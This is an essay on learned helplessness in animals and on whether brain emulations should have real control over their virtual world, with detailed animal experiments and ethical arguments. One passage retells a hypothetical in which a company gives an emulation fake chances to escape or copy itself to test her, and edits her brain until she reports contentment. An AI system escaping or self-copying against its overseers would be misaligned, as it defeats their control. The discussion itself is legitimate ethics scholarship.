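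The effect also seems to depend on the place. Yoked flies that the experimenters took out and put back in the same box were still less active than their partners, but not in a heat box of similar size or in an open arena. Yoked males also courted females as much as other males did. Longer or harsher treatment may have wider effects. *A systematic study of learned helplessness in Drosophila melanogaster* (Yang, 2015) describes a 1996 experiment in which flies that had been shaken inescapably were slower to escape in a different apparatus 12 hours later. *Drosophila melanogaster as a neurobehavioral model for sex differences in stress response* summarises another experiment, in which male flies were vibrated for a long time without food or water. They then failed to climb, and hungry ones failed to eat sweet glycerol. Lithium, a treatment for mood disorders, reduced both problems, and serotonin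 neurons influenced the flies' state through the mushroom bodies, a centre for learning in the insect brain.

Flies show helplessness-like behaviour even though they have no prefrontal cortex or dorsal raphe nucleus and only about 40 serotonin neurons in each half of the brain. The behaviour therefore does not need the circuit that produces it in rats. Yang and colleagues suggested that the flies' state had a "possibly mood-like" component, but slow walking alone cannot show that a fly feels bad.

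### A spinal cord without a brain

James Grau's laboratory at Texas A&M University cuts a rat's spinal cord at chest level, so that no signals pass between the brain and the hind legs, and then tests what the lower part of the cord can learn alone. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) reviews the results.

The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg drops far enough, the electrode touches salt water and completes a circuit that shocks a leg muscle. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the electrode out of the water and stops the shock. Yoked rats and unshocked rats are the other two groups in the triadic design.

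Researchers had tried this design decades earlier and concluded that the cord could learn, but critics showed that a leg with no memory could produce the same difference between the groups. A yoked leg often drops into the water first and stays there until its partner's leg drops too, because only then does a shock lift them both. It therefore spends more time in the water even if neither leg learns anything. Grau and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how long the leg stays up, minute by minute:

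response duration = (60 seconds − time in the water) / (number of flexions + 1)

A leg's score for each minute is the number of seconds it spends out of the water, divided by one more than the number of times it bends. A leg that bends 49 times and spends 10 seconds in the water scores 1 second. If it later bends 9 times and spends 2 seconds in the water, it scores 5.8 seconds. A leg that only reacts would not improve in this way. Over 30 minutes, rats whose leg position controlled the shock kept the leg up for longer and longer, but the yoked rats did not.

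The experimenters then gave all three groups control. The previously unshocked rats learned, and the rats that had already had control learned somewhat faster. The yoked rats failed to learn, although their legs bent more often than those of the other groups, so they were exposed many times to the connection between leg position and shock. As in the task where rats had to hold back a movement to escape, stillness cannot explain the failure.

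Six minutes of uncontrollable shock, about 180 brief pulses, blocks this learning in the spinal cord for up to 48 hours. Shocks to one leg also block learning in the other, as do shocks to the tail. Half an hour of controllable shock beforehand prevents the deficit, much as it does in whole rats. The learning depends on a circuit within a short stretch of the lower cord. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes a similar experiment in mice, whose spinal cords learned to reposition a leg within ten minutes and retained the memory the next day.

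The spinal cord may detect control by a fairly simple mechanism. The rats did not learn when the experimenters delayed the start of each shock by 100 milliseconds, but delaying only the end did not affect learning. Grau and colleagues therefore think that the cord registers whether shocks keep starting at the same leg position. If they do, the position signal alone comes to trigger bending. This needs signals about the body's position and the shock, and some lasting change that links them, but not a rich expectation about the future.

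#### Why the behaviour does not show feeling

Cutting a rat's spinal cord severs the fibres that carry signals up to the brain, so the rat perceives no pain from shocks to its legs. The isolated cord still meets most of the criteria researchers use for learned helplessness. Identical shocks have different effects depending on whether they can be controlled, the resulting deficit lasts for days and spreads to another limb, and earlier control protects against it. If these signs were enough to show suffering, they would show that the isolated cord suffers too.

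Someone could accept that the spinal cord has feelings of its own, separate from the rat's. Nobody can rule this out, but few people believe it, and helplessness would be a strange reason to believe it. A better reply is that whole rats do much more than fail to learn. Among other changes, they become more fearful, which involves brain regions that many researchers connect with emotion. But this is evidence about rats, and it comes from the rest of their brains. The failure to learn alone is weak evidence that any animal or emulation suffers.

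The spinal result also doesn't show that flies feel nothing, since a behaviour can occur with or without feeling. Under the principle of assuming the most, researchers should still assume that an emulated fly could have whatever mental life a fly may have. Helplessness in the emulation would be good evidence that it copies the fly accurately, but would add little evidence that the fly feels.

A lack of control can also do harm that isn't felt at the time. According to *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, uncontrollable stimulation impairs rats' recovery of walking for more than six weeks after a bruise to the spinal cord. This leaves the rats worse off whether or not they noticed the stimulation.

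### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself and then ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputes this, and the company made a more modest claim in its technical account.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a wiring diagram (a connectome) of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The simulated body has 87 joints and moves in a physics engine. Every 15 milliseconds, the software calculates how the brain responds to what the fly senses and then moves the body. Eon's engineers say this interval may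 be too long for some behaviours.

A living fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon's model uses only a handful. Two types steer, one sets forward speed, others make the fly clean its antennae, and a motor neuron extends the mouthparts. Controllers that Eon trained to imitate the movements of real flies convert these signals into leg movements. The engineers compare this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. They call the model's vision "decorative", because activity in the visual neurons hardly affects behaviour.

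By the contingency definition, Eon's fly has some control, because its steering affects which taste signals reach it. But it has little capacity to benefit from control or be harmed by lacking it. Its makers say that internal state, learning, hormonal changes and plasticity (the ability of connections to change with experience) are largely missing. If someone gave this fly 20 minutes of uncontrollable shocks, its neurons would respond to each shock, but almost nothing in the model could retain the experience, so afterwards the fly should walk as it did before. While the shocks lasted, it might still differ from a fly that had control, for the same mechanical reason that misled the early spinal cord researchers.

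Even if a virtual fly did stop walking, the cause might not lie in the copied brain. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team reported that a network wired like a nematode worm's nervous system could drive a digital fly's body (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). The worm has 302 neurons and no legs, so training must have supplied the walking. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, similarly argues that code in the body model of Eon's fly corrects errors in the brain model. Memory and emotional valence, meaning whether a state is good or bad for the animal, matter most for helplessness, and Carboncopies says an emulation should reproduce them too.

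Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposed a more complete emulation than Eon has built. It would combine the wiring with realistic models of each neuron and an approximate model of the rest of the insect's physiology. He thought this was achievable within 20 years.

#### Beat Saber and a feeling of wrongness

In early September 2026 the Janelia research campus and Google released a new connectome of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,000 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which lets modellers link a simulated brain to a body. Within weeks, hobbyists had connected it to Doom, Minecraft, Super Mario 64, the rhythm game Beat Saber and a robot, and others had used it to trade cryptocurrency.

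Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, denies that these demos amount to uploading a fly. Most of those whose source he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demo said it had overlearned a single track and made little use of visual input. In other demos, a trained program on top of the connectome produces the behaviour, or training changes the network itself, so the fly's wiring is irrelevant. The wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. The simplest simulations therefore give every neuron the same properties and multiply all connection counts by a single constant.

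Mineault also says that virtual fly brains are not conscious and that nobody is running a torture chamber for flies, after a Reddit user suggested something similar. His technical points count most directly against the claim that these brains are uploads. They also make torture unlikely, since a program that barely uses its input can hardly be tormented by it. But on some theories, consciousness requires much less than a faithful copy of a brain, and a missing loop does not refute those theories.

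The technology blogger Matt Webb (2026) felt "moral queasiness" about demos of the fruit fly connectome, although he thinks it is unlikely to be sentient. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, he treats sentience as a scale and is concerned because the connectome comes from a living animal and might be an ancestor of future software that can feel. He worries less about this fly than about the habits people are forming, since the next connectome could come from a cat or a human baby. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, but he asks people to begin practising respect and gratitude.

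Webb's worry does not depend on the present models having feelings, so better evidence that they have none would not remove it. But an operator could not work out what to do for a particular copy from respect alone, because that depends on which parts of the original the copy includes.

### Incomplete copies of a mammal brain

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. An early emulation of a mammal's brain will probably be incomplete in its own ways. Nobody has built one, so the predictions that follow are inferences from experiments in which researchers silenced, drugged or destroyed one part of a rat's brain. Most of those rats were male and went through a single session of shock. The rest of each rat's brain still worked, whereas an emulation that lacks something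 from the start could go wrong in ways that no rat has shown.

Control can help a subject by cutting an unpleasant event short. In male rats, it also prevents some after-effects even when the event lasts as long as it does for rats without control. The table distinguishes between learning to stop a virtual shock and being protected by stopping it.

| Copy of a male rat | Can it learn a new way to stop the shock? | Would long, uncontrollable shock leave it helpless? | Would control prevent this? |
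|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connections never change | Probably not | Depends on its serotonin receptors | Only through what the original had learned |
| No serotonin release | Probably | Probably not | Nothing to prevent |
| Raphe works, prefrontal restraint does not | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the principle of assuming the most, an operator should treat all of these copies as able to suffer, because none of the parts they lack is known to be necessary for feeling.

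#### Connections that never change

An operator might copy every connection in a rat's brain at its strength on the day of the scan and then keep those strengths fixed. If the rat had learned to turn a wheel, the copy could turn a virtual wheel to end a shock, but it probably could not learn to use a new device. Living rats apparently need only one of the two learning regions of the striatum to master the wheel, but neither region could learn in this copy. The copy might track the link between an action and its result for a few seconds through ongoing activity alone, though nobody knows how much that would help. An operator could therefore install a button with a contingency of 0.7 and do the copy almost no good.

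A long shock could still harm an emulated brain whose synapses are fixed. Its raphe would release serotonin as the original's did, and on the revised theory the resulting passivity needs no learning. How long the passivity lasts depends on whether the receptors that normally quiet the raphe can lose their sensitivity, which modellers might not think of as plasticity. If the receptors can, the copy should be helpless for a few days, like a rat. If the model fixes them as well, the effect should end soon after the shock.

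Fixed receptors would also preserve the state the brain was in when it was scanned. A copy of a rat scanned the day after inescapable shock might stay helpless for as long as it ran, because it could not recover as living rats do within days. Similarly, a copy of a rat that had once controlled shocks should keep its protection indefinitely, since living rats needed no new proteins to use theirs.

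Webb guesses that experience and learning are "basically the same thing". If so, a copy that cannot learn would feel nothing. There is some reason to doubt this, because people with severe amnesia feel pain even though they form almost no new lasting memories of events. However, their brains can still change in other ways.

#### No serotonin

Modellers still largely leave out neuromodulators, so the copy without serotonin may be the most likely of these to exist. Rats do not become helpless if experimenters quiet the raphe, which releases serotonin, so this copy should escape normally the next day whether or not it could stop the earlier shocks. It could probably learn to stop a shock, so without control it would lose the chance to shorten the shock.

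If a copy behaved normally the day after a shock, that would be poor evidence that the shock had not hurt. The rat experiments explain why serotonin makes an animal passive and fearful after a shock, but they do not show that pain depends on serotonin. The sugar water tests in rats suggest that a copy might also lose some capacity for pleasure and still pass every test of escape.

In the spinal cord, by contrast, serotonin can protect learning. Grau and colleagues report that in uninjured rats, serotonin fibres running down from the brain prevent uncontrollable shock from blocking the cord's ability to learn. Blocking one type of serotonin receptor in the cord removed this protection. A copy of the whole nervous system without serotonin might therefore avoid the passivity that the raphe produces but lose the ability to learn new leg responses after uncontrollable stimulation.

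A modeller might instead set serotonin to a constant level. Exciting the raphe with a drug is enough to make a rat helpless, so a copy with serotonin set too high could be passive and fearful from the start, even if nothing in its virtual world caused this. Because the level is fixed, giving the copy control over its world would not lower it.

#### An alarm without a brake

The most vulnerable copy would have a raphe that responds to shock and a prefrontal cortex that fails to restrain the raphe. This could happen if a scan missed some of the long fibres between them, or if the model made the inhibitory neurons in the raphe too weak. Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex are a close match, since they became helpless even though they learned to stop the shocks.

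A copy like this could learn to end a shock early and would benefit from doing so. But control would not protect it from the after-effects of the shock it did receive, so the next day it would be no better off than a yoked partner that got identical shocks but could not stop them. To prevent this, its operator would have to keep long unpleasant events out of its world, or quiet its serotonin neurons directly, as experimenters have done in rats.

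A complete copy of a female rat might have the same problem in the wheel task as living females do. Its restraining pathway would be intact, though, so a different task might activate it.

The operator would not notice either problem during the shocks, because the rat would learn to turn the wheel within a few trials and end every shock. The operator would find the damage only by testing the rat in a new place a day later.

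## The argument for an agency requirement, premise by premise

An agency requirement is a rule that an emulation must have real control over specified outcomes in its environment. The helplessness findings support such a rule through an argument with five premises.

1. Prolonged unpleasant events that a subject cannot control do harm that identical events under its control do not.
2. A faithful emulation of that subject would come to the same harm.
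3. An emulation's life will contain such events.
4. Its operator decides whether it can control them.
5. Giving it real control is the best acceptable way to prevent the harm.

Therefore, the operator ought to give the emulation real control over those events.

The last step also relies on the moral assumption that whoever holds power over others should protect them from serious harm if the burden of doing so is reasonable. Few people would reject that assumption. Critics are more likely to reject one of the numbered premises, and the fifth is the easiest to attack.

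### Whether the harm is real and whether a copy inherits it

Helplessness plausibly makes rats' lives worse even if no further shock comes, because helpless rats become more fearful and avoid other rats. Someone could accept every result from the shuttle box and still deny that helplessness harms the animal, since passivity can be a sensible response, as Špinka holds, but the yoked dogs stayed passive even when they could have escaped.

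The first premise is still too broad because control leaves some effects of shock unchanged, does not protect female rats in the wheel task, and prevents deficits that usually fade within days. The evidence supports the narrower premise that control prevents some of the harm that prolonged unpleasant events do to some subjects.

The triadic design also leaves out the most obvious benefit of control. Outside an experiment, an animal with an off switch gets less of whatever it switches off. If a virtual noise would last ten minutes and an emulated mouse can stop it after ten seconds, the mouse avoids 590 seconds of noise. This holds for a female mouse, a copy without serotonin, and any other copy that can learn to use the switch. The benefit is a good reason to provide control, and it does not depend on any theory of helplessness. However, the operator could spare the mouse all of the noise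 by never playing it.

If the second premise concerns only behaviour, it is nearly true by definition, because a faithful emulation reproduces the circuits that make the original passive. Whether the passivity is bad for the emulation depends on whether anything can be good or bad for it. The 67 experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* judged brain simulations the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, though the sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. Most of them doubted that a system without experience could have any welfare. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it could, because consciousness is not necessary for every welfare good. On that view, an emulated mouse that felt nothing might still be worse off if it never got what it wanted.

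An operator can act without settling this question. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. They add that people can wrong someone by exposing them to undue risk, even if no harm results.

Copying makes small probabilities matter more. Suppose an operator is 99% sure that emulated mice feel nothing and runs 10,000 of them through a long, loud noise. The 1% chance of harming 10,000 mice is equivalent in expectation to harming 100. The operator has to program a working off switch for the noise only once, and every copy gets it. If the runs are exactly alike, the total harm may be smaller, because identical brain states may not produce separate experiences, a question on which philosophers disagree.

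### Where the unpleasant events come from

An operator could reject the third premise by promising to write a world in which nothing bad happens. But many researchers will want emulations to study pain, disease and depression. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 simulation of the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, whose makers remarked that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limits. Unlimited interventions may be harmless on a crude model, but they would not be on a faithful one.

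Commercial operators might have similar reasons. Bradley and Saad tell a story set in 2080 about Emma, a human-like emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants Emma's goals to stay safe under pressure, so it puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, and adjusts her brain whenever she reacts badly. The company's motive is easy to understand, though the story is not a forecast.

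Unpleasant events can also start inside the emulated brain. A copied mouse would get hungry and frightened because the original did, and errors in the model could cause states that no living mouse has. Before Emma thinks coherently, she goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing, and for roughly the last million her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. A gentle virtual world would not prevent such states, and a lever that turned off a virtual noise would not stop a panic that began in the model. To control such an event, the emulation would need a lever that acted on its own brain, for example by releasing a virtual sedative.

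The fourth premise follows from how virtual worlds work, but it is less clear how much responsibility it creates. Wild animals have less control than people tend to imagine. *Freedom and Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2021) cites the zoologist Heini Hediger, who pointed out that territorial neighbours, predators and the location of food confine wild animals to small areas and fixed routes. It is not obvious why an emulated mouse should be able to stop the rain when a wild mouse cannot.

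Browning and Veit conclude that the two kinds of restriction differ mainly in their cause. Ecological processes restrict wild animals and people restrict captive ones, but an animal doesn't necessarily feel worse because a person is responsible. The cause does matter for accountability, because whoever wrote the virtual rain is responsible for it and for whether there is a shelter, while nobody chose to make the wild mouse wet.

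Sometimes an operator cannot give everyone control. Two emulations in one room cannot both decide whether the music plays if one wants it and the other doesn't. Giving a person control over whether a friend leaves would take that decision away from the friend. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for things like noise, light, temperature and food, and weakest for what other minds do.

### Control before adversity

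The revised theory of helplessness doesn't change the comparison in the first premise, because controllable and uncontrollable shocks still have different effects. But it changes what an operator would have to do. If passivity came from learning that action is useless, an operator could prevent it by never imposing long events that the emulation cannot control. If passivity is instead the brain's unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, any such event can cause it unless the emulation detects that it has control. The operator would then have to do more than avoid deliberate cruelty, because accidents can also cause passivity.

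Suppose a software fault leaves an alarm sounding all night in a virtual cage. In the morning, the operator cannot give the mouse control over what has already happened. The mouse would have needed to experience control before the alarm to get the protection that earlier control gave male rats.

Immunization in rats apparently required a bad event, however, as Baratta and colleagues concluded. An operator who wanted to protect an emulated mouse might therefore have to subject it to something unpleasant that it could stop, in case something worse happened later. Let *h* be the harm done by this practice, *H* the harm that the protection would prevent, and *q* the probability that the worse event happens while the protection lasts. The practice is good for the mouse only if

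q × H > h

If the prevented harm is 50 times as bad as the practice, the practice is worthwhile only if the worse event is more than 2% likely. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the rats' practice was severe, at 100 electric shocks. Researchers would first need to find out how mild a practice event can be and still protect against a worse one.

An operator could also put one emulated mouse through the practice, save its brain state and start every later copy from it, which no keeper of living animals can do. With *n* copies, the condition becomes n × q × H > h, so for 1,000 copies the worse event would need to be only 0.002% likely for each copy. Only one mouse would go through the practice, but every copy would start with whatever memory that mouse had of it.

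Gaining control after adversity may still help. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, people made fewer attempts to avoid an unpleasant tone after repeated exposure to tones they could not control. They started avoiding again when they were given control in a new setting, and those who recovered most had stronger activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The study found no overall difference in behaviour between unpleasant and neutral tones during the uncontrollable phase, so some participants may simply have lost interest in a task where their actions had no effect. The result is still useful to an operator who discovers the alarm only in the morning and can then give the emulated mind control.

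Some designers of human environments already rely on the revised theory. The review *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing* says that people and animals expect to have no control by default, and that detecting control suppresses helplessness. This goes further than the rat experiments, which found an unlearned response to prolonged shock and did not measure what the rats expected. Either way, the practical advice is to give residents opportunities for control that they can notice.

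If an emulated mouse is warm, fed and undisturbed, the helplessness findings give no reason to let it control anything, because its raphe does not surge and its prefrontal cortex has nothing to restrain. The yoked rearing experiments give some reason to provide control over food and light, but they do not separate the benefits of control from those of predictability, so the claim that a contented emulation is owed control needs a different argument.

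### Three substitutes for control

An operator could try to prevent the harm without giving the emulation control. The options are to remove the unpleasant events, edit the brain so that they do no lasting damage, or make the emulation falsely believe it has control.

Removing an unnecessary stressor is better than giving control over it. Rats that could stop every shock still lost some of their preference for sugar water, as yoked rats did. A virtual cage with electric shocks and a wheel that stops them is therefore worse than a cage with neither.

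Some unpleasant events have to stay, though. Hunger makes a mouse eat, and a copy without it would soon stop behaving like a mouse. A laboratory that studies pain needs events that another operator would delete. A human life with nothing unpleasant in it would have no failures, arguments or difficult work, and Bradley and Saad accept that some suffering is good on balance, such as a runner's in a race. Operators also can't remove events they don't foresee, such as an alarm getting stuck.

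Editing the brain has strong experimental support, at least in male rats. Exciting the prefrontal cortex or quieting the raphe prevented helplessness even though the rats had no control. An operator could do the same to an emulation by changing a few numbers, without surgery or injections. If the brain's response to an event is what matters, a precise edit might protect the emulation better than a lever it has to discover and learn to use.

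But even with the edit, the mouse would still hear ten minutes of noise. Nobody knows whether the edit would preserve the capacity for pleasure, which control does not protect. The raphe also has many functions besides producing helplessness, so a permanent change could have effects that no short experiment would reveal. The edited copy might also be a poor model of the animal the laboratory wanted to study.

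Editing also makes it easier for operators to remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Emma's makers have an obvious interest in her saying that she enjoys her unpaid work, and they can alter her until she says so. Bradley and Saad argue that consent does not count if it results from earlier deception and brainwashing. This objection does not apply to every edit. Patients take ketamine to relieve depression, and a human emulation could reasonably ask for an equivalent before an unpleasant procedure. An emulated mouse cannot ask, so its operator would need other evidence that the edit helps the mouse rather than just making it look calmer.

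Faking control may not work, even though Meier and colleagues found a link between perceived control and mood. About half of their participants without control reported having none. An illusion is also difficult to maintain. Suppose a noise in an emulated person's room always lasts sixty seconds, and the button on her wall does nothing. If she presses it after five seconds one day, after forty the next, and not at all on the third, she will soon see that it makes no difference.

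To keep her convinced, the software would have to stop the noise soon after each press and let it continue when she did not press. Her pressing would then change when the noise stops, so the button would work by the contingency definition. A fake button can fool a subject that rarely tests it, and a recording can fool an exact copy that acts just as the original did, but only a working button will convince a subject that keeps testing. In a virtual room, a real button takes little more work to program than a fake one, so the main reason to fake control is that the operator wants the noise to run its full length.

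Faking control is also dishonest. Emma's company repeatedly gives her fake chances to escape or copy herself to see what she will do. Bradley and Saad count deception on this scale as a wrong in itself, particularly because it is not mainly for her benefit. It is less clear that anyone can lie to a mouse, which doesn't know the operator exists. But a mouse can still form a false expectation, and when that expectation fails, the mouse may react as Hanson and colleagues' monkeys did when their lever stopped working.

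| | Does the event get shorter? | Does it prevent passivity and fear afterwards? | Does it protect the capacity for pleasure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real control | Yes, if the subject uses it | In male rats, with goal-directed learning | Only as far as the event gets shorter |
| Removing the event | It does not happen | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the brain | No | In male rats | Unknown |
| Faking control | No | Unknown, though some people feel better | Unknown |

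The fifth premise is therefore false as a general claim. It is more plausible for prolonged unpleasant events that have to remain in an emulation's world, because real control can shorten them and does not require the operator to deceive the emulation or alter its brain. The helplessness argument then supports a conditional rule that operators should remove the unpleasant events they can and give the emulation control over the rest.

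### Control as good in itself

Another argument for control applies even in a pleasant world. Something is instrumentally good if it leads to other good things, and intrinsically good if it is good in itself. The National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011) raises the question of which kind of good freedom is for captives who have everything they need and do not suffer. If they are still worse off than they would be if free, their freedom must matter for some reason other than meeting their needs or preventing suffering.

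Browning and Veit describe several ways freedom might be intrinsically good for an animal. The first is that exercising control might feel good whatever it achieves. They cite an experiment in which monkeys had a switch for the lights in their enclosure. The monkeys turned the lights up when they were low and down when they were high, so they did not seem to be aiming for a favourite brightness. They may have liked having an effect, though they may also have liked variety. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, would call this value instrumental, because control would matter only for the pleasure it produces.

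An animal might also value its freedom for its own sake, but this seems to require a concept of freedom and of itself as an agent. Browning and Veit doubt that most animals have these concepts. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Alasdair Cochrane similarly argues that most animals' interest in liberty can only be instrumental, because an intrinsic interest requires the ability to form, revise and pursue one's own idea of a good life.

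Even a purely instrumental interest in control can justify providing a good deal of it. Schmidt (2015) argues in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* that the freedom of animals should be an important goal even if its value to them is only instrumental. One reason is that an animal with control, like the marmosets that could switch on their own light, can get what it wants when it wants it without the keeper having to guess.

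In *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, Wilcox (2021) imagines Florence, a horse on a nature reserve whose ranger plans every minute of her day and satisfies all the desires that contribute to her wellbeing. Florence never chooses anything. Wilcox thinks that even with those desires satisfied, she lacks something important, the chance to determine the course of her own life. No ranger could anticipate a living horse's desires this completely, but an operator might be able to read hunger directly from an emulated horse's neurons and provide hay before she took a step.

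Wilcox defends this by comparing animals with people who have severe intellectual disabilities. Some of these people cannot reflect on their values or make a life plan, but they make everyday choices, and most of us think they should be free to. He imagines James, a severely autistic man who sometimes prefers to sit alone even though he would enjoy a game of Jenga more. A support worker knows James likes to obey instructions, so she orders him to play. James has a better afternoon, but the order seems wrong. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 likewise protects the everyday choices of people who cannot make major decisions, even when those choices do not benefit them. Wilcox concludes that being able to act on one's own desires is enough to make liberty intrinsically valuable, and that many animals have this ability.

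The comparison is more persuasive than the story about the horse. Wilcox adds that if Florence were free, she would come to want particular things, such as a swim in one lake or the company of one horse and not another. But then her routine deprives her of desires she could have satisfied, and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can count that as a loss. The reaction to James's case may also have other sources, including a justified fear of giving carers the power to manipulate the people they look after. Defenders of Cochrane's view could say this fear is a good reason to protect James's choices even if they have no value in themselves.

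Nozick's experience machine seems to bear on emulations more directly, because an emulation already lives inside a computer. Browning and Veit compare the machine with an episode in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*, in which aliens keep a human couple on display and entertain them with investments that they believe they are managing. The couple enjoy their successes, but many readers feel that something is missing from their lives, because what they do has no real connection to what happens. Browning and Veit are not convinced that such cases prove that human welfare requires autonomy, and they think that even if the cases do prove this, the reasons do not readily apply to animals. But they define animal welfare as consisting only of feelings, so on their account freedom that an animal never feels could not count towards its welfare.

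In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes virtual worlds from Nozick's machine. The machine runs a programmed sequence of experiences, whereas someone in an ordinary virtual world makes choices that affect what happens next. Chalmers also argues that virtual objects are real objects made of digital processes and that events in a virtual world really happen, so an emulated mouse that opens a virtual door has really opened a virtual door. *AI Wellbeing* makes a related point about desires. If a normal person in a simulation would still have beliefs and desires, then beliefs and desires can be about a simulated environment. The mouse can therefore want a virtual noise to stop and get what it wants.

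So Nozick's machine is troubling mostly because its users lack control, and an emulation in a closed loop can avoid that. Nozick also worried that the machine limits its users to a world that people have made, and a closed loop doesn't remove this limit. Cities impose it too, to some extent, but people can leave a city. A human emulation that mistakenly believes it lives in a physical house may also object to the deception, even if it has real control over the house.

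If control is good in itself, an agency requirement applies even to pleasant worlds, which is more than the helplessness findings can justify. The requirement may also be too weak, because an emulation might control the lights, the food and the doors and still be unable to leave its operator's computer. Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?* argues that if freedom has noninstrumental value for animals, then farming, zoos and animal research are all open to question. Browning and Veit reply for zoo animals that freedom could be intrinsically good and still be only one part of welfare, so safety and health might outweigh it. An operator could make the same argument, but only if the emulation is in fact safe.

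### Vulnerability and institutions

Operators can ignore even a sound argument about what they ought to do, so the argument alone may not protect any emulation. Chomanski therefore treats vulnerability mainly as a problem for institutions. He adapts Vrousalis's definition so that vulnerability comes in degrees. A subject is less vulnerable if several independent providers can meet its need, if the need is less important, or if a provider has less discretion to refuse. A working lever does not reduce an emulation's vulnerability much if the operator can disconnect the lever at any time.

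Chomanski illustrates this with a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will carry an implant that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone always does what justice requires, but must refuse in a world of cruel people. The implant is the same in both worlds, so whether it is acceptable to make someone this vulnerable depends on what other people can be expected to do with the power. Real people fall somewhere in between, and institutions have to give them reasons to behave well.

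Chomanski is sceptical of institutions with a single authority. A body that licenses the creation of emulations could come under the influence of the companies seeking licences. He cites studies that found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he sees little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. Sandberg suggested giving human emulations legal ownership or protection of the hardware they run on, but Chomanski replies that the people enforcing this would be as imperfect as the operators. He also expects voters to know and care too little about emulations to hold officials to account.

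He prefers competition. Human emulations could earn money, pay companies to protect them, and switch to another company if the first did a poor job. They might also choose which country to belong to, so that governments competed for their taxes. Protection companies would then have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, who would be potential customers.

The proposal only works if the emulation already has a kind of control that its operator may withhold. To switch companies, it has to know that other companies exist, send a message out of its world and have somewhere else to run. An operator who can edit its brain could also make it content with its current company. Chomanski argues that laboratories would be hard to keep secret because running emulations takes staff and resources, and that protection companies could look for them, perhaps by monitoring energy use. That might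 help outsiders find an emulation, but it would not guarantee that the emulation could ask for help. For human emulations, control over communication and exit therefore matters more than control over light or noise, because they need it to protect their other interests.

Competition of this kind would not work for an emulated cat or mouse, which cannot sign a contract or apply for citizenship. Chomanski also doubts that existing animal law would protect them, since the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He suggests letting other people sue on behalf of mistreated animal emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but it would also let them profit when abuse occurs, a problem he thinks liability insurers might help to limit. He admits that countries might compete for research by weakening their definitions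 of abuse.

Human and animal emulations have different interests, so they are not owed the same control. If a human and a mouse emulation can both hear a painful noise and learn to use a switch that stops it, the helplessness argument supports giving the switch to both, even though the mouse's mind is simpler. A human emulation has further claims because it can understand its situation. It can object to deception, decide whether it wants copies of itself, and refuse an edit to its brain. It can also choose to give up control, as aeroplane passengers do, and Chomanski thinks this consent is part of what makes the passengers' dependence acceptable.

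A mouse cannot consent to losing control, so an operator can find out what it wants only by giving it options and watching what it does. Wilcox would also let keepers stop an animal from doing something that would badly harm it, because it may not understand the risk. In a virtual world, the operator often does not need to take that choice away, because an emulated dog that eats something poisonous falls ill only if someone has programmed the poison to work.

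## What an agency requirement would ask for and how to check it

An instruction to give an emulation control over its environment is too vague to follow or enforce, because almost any virtual cage responds to something. A usable agency requirement would name the outcome the emulation must be able to change, an action it can discover and perform to change it, the smallest acceptable contingency between them, and the longest acceptable delay. For the noisy room, it might require that pressing the wall button end any noise above 80 decibels within ten seconds, with a contingency of at least 0.7, for as long as the room runs. An inspector could test whether a room meets this rule. The figures are illustrations, and suitable ones would differ between species.

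### What the control could be over

The most basic candidate requirement is a working sensorimotor loop, so that the view shifts when the emulation turns its head. All other control depends on it, since a mouse that cannot move its paw cannot press a lever. The kittens carried in baskets and the mice reared with unresponsive scenes also failed to develop normal abilities. But neuroscientists often show an animal a fixed sequence of images to see how its neurons respond, and they will want to do the same with an emulation to check that it matches the animal. After two minutes in an unresponsive scene, zebrafish larvae swam normally as soon as it responded again, so short interruptions probably do them no lasting harm. A rule could therefore allow short sessions like these in a copy of an adult brain and forbid long ones in a developing brain.

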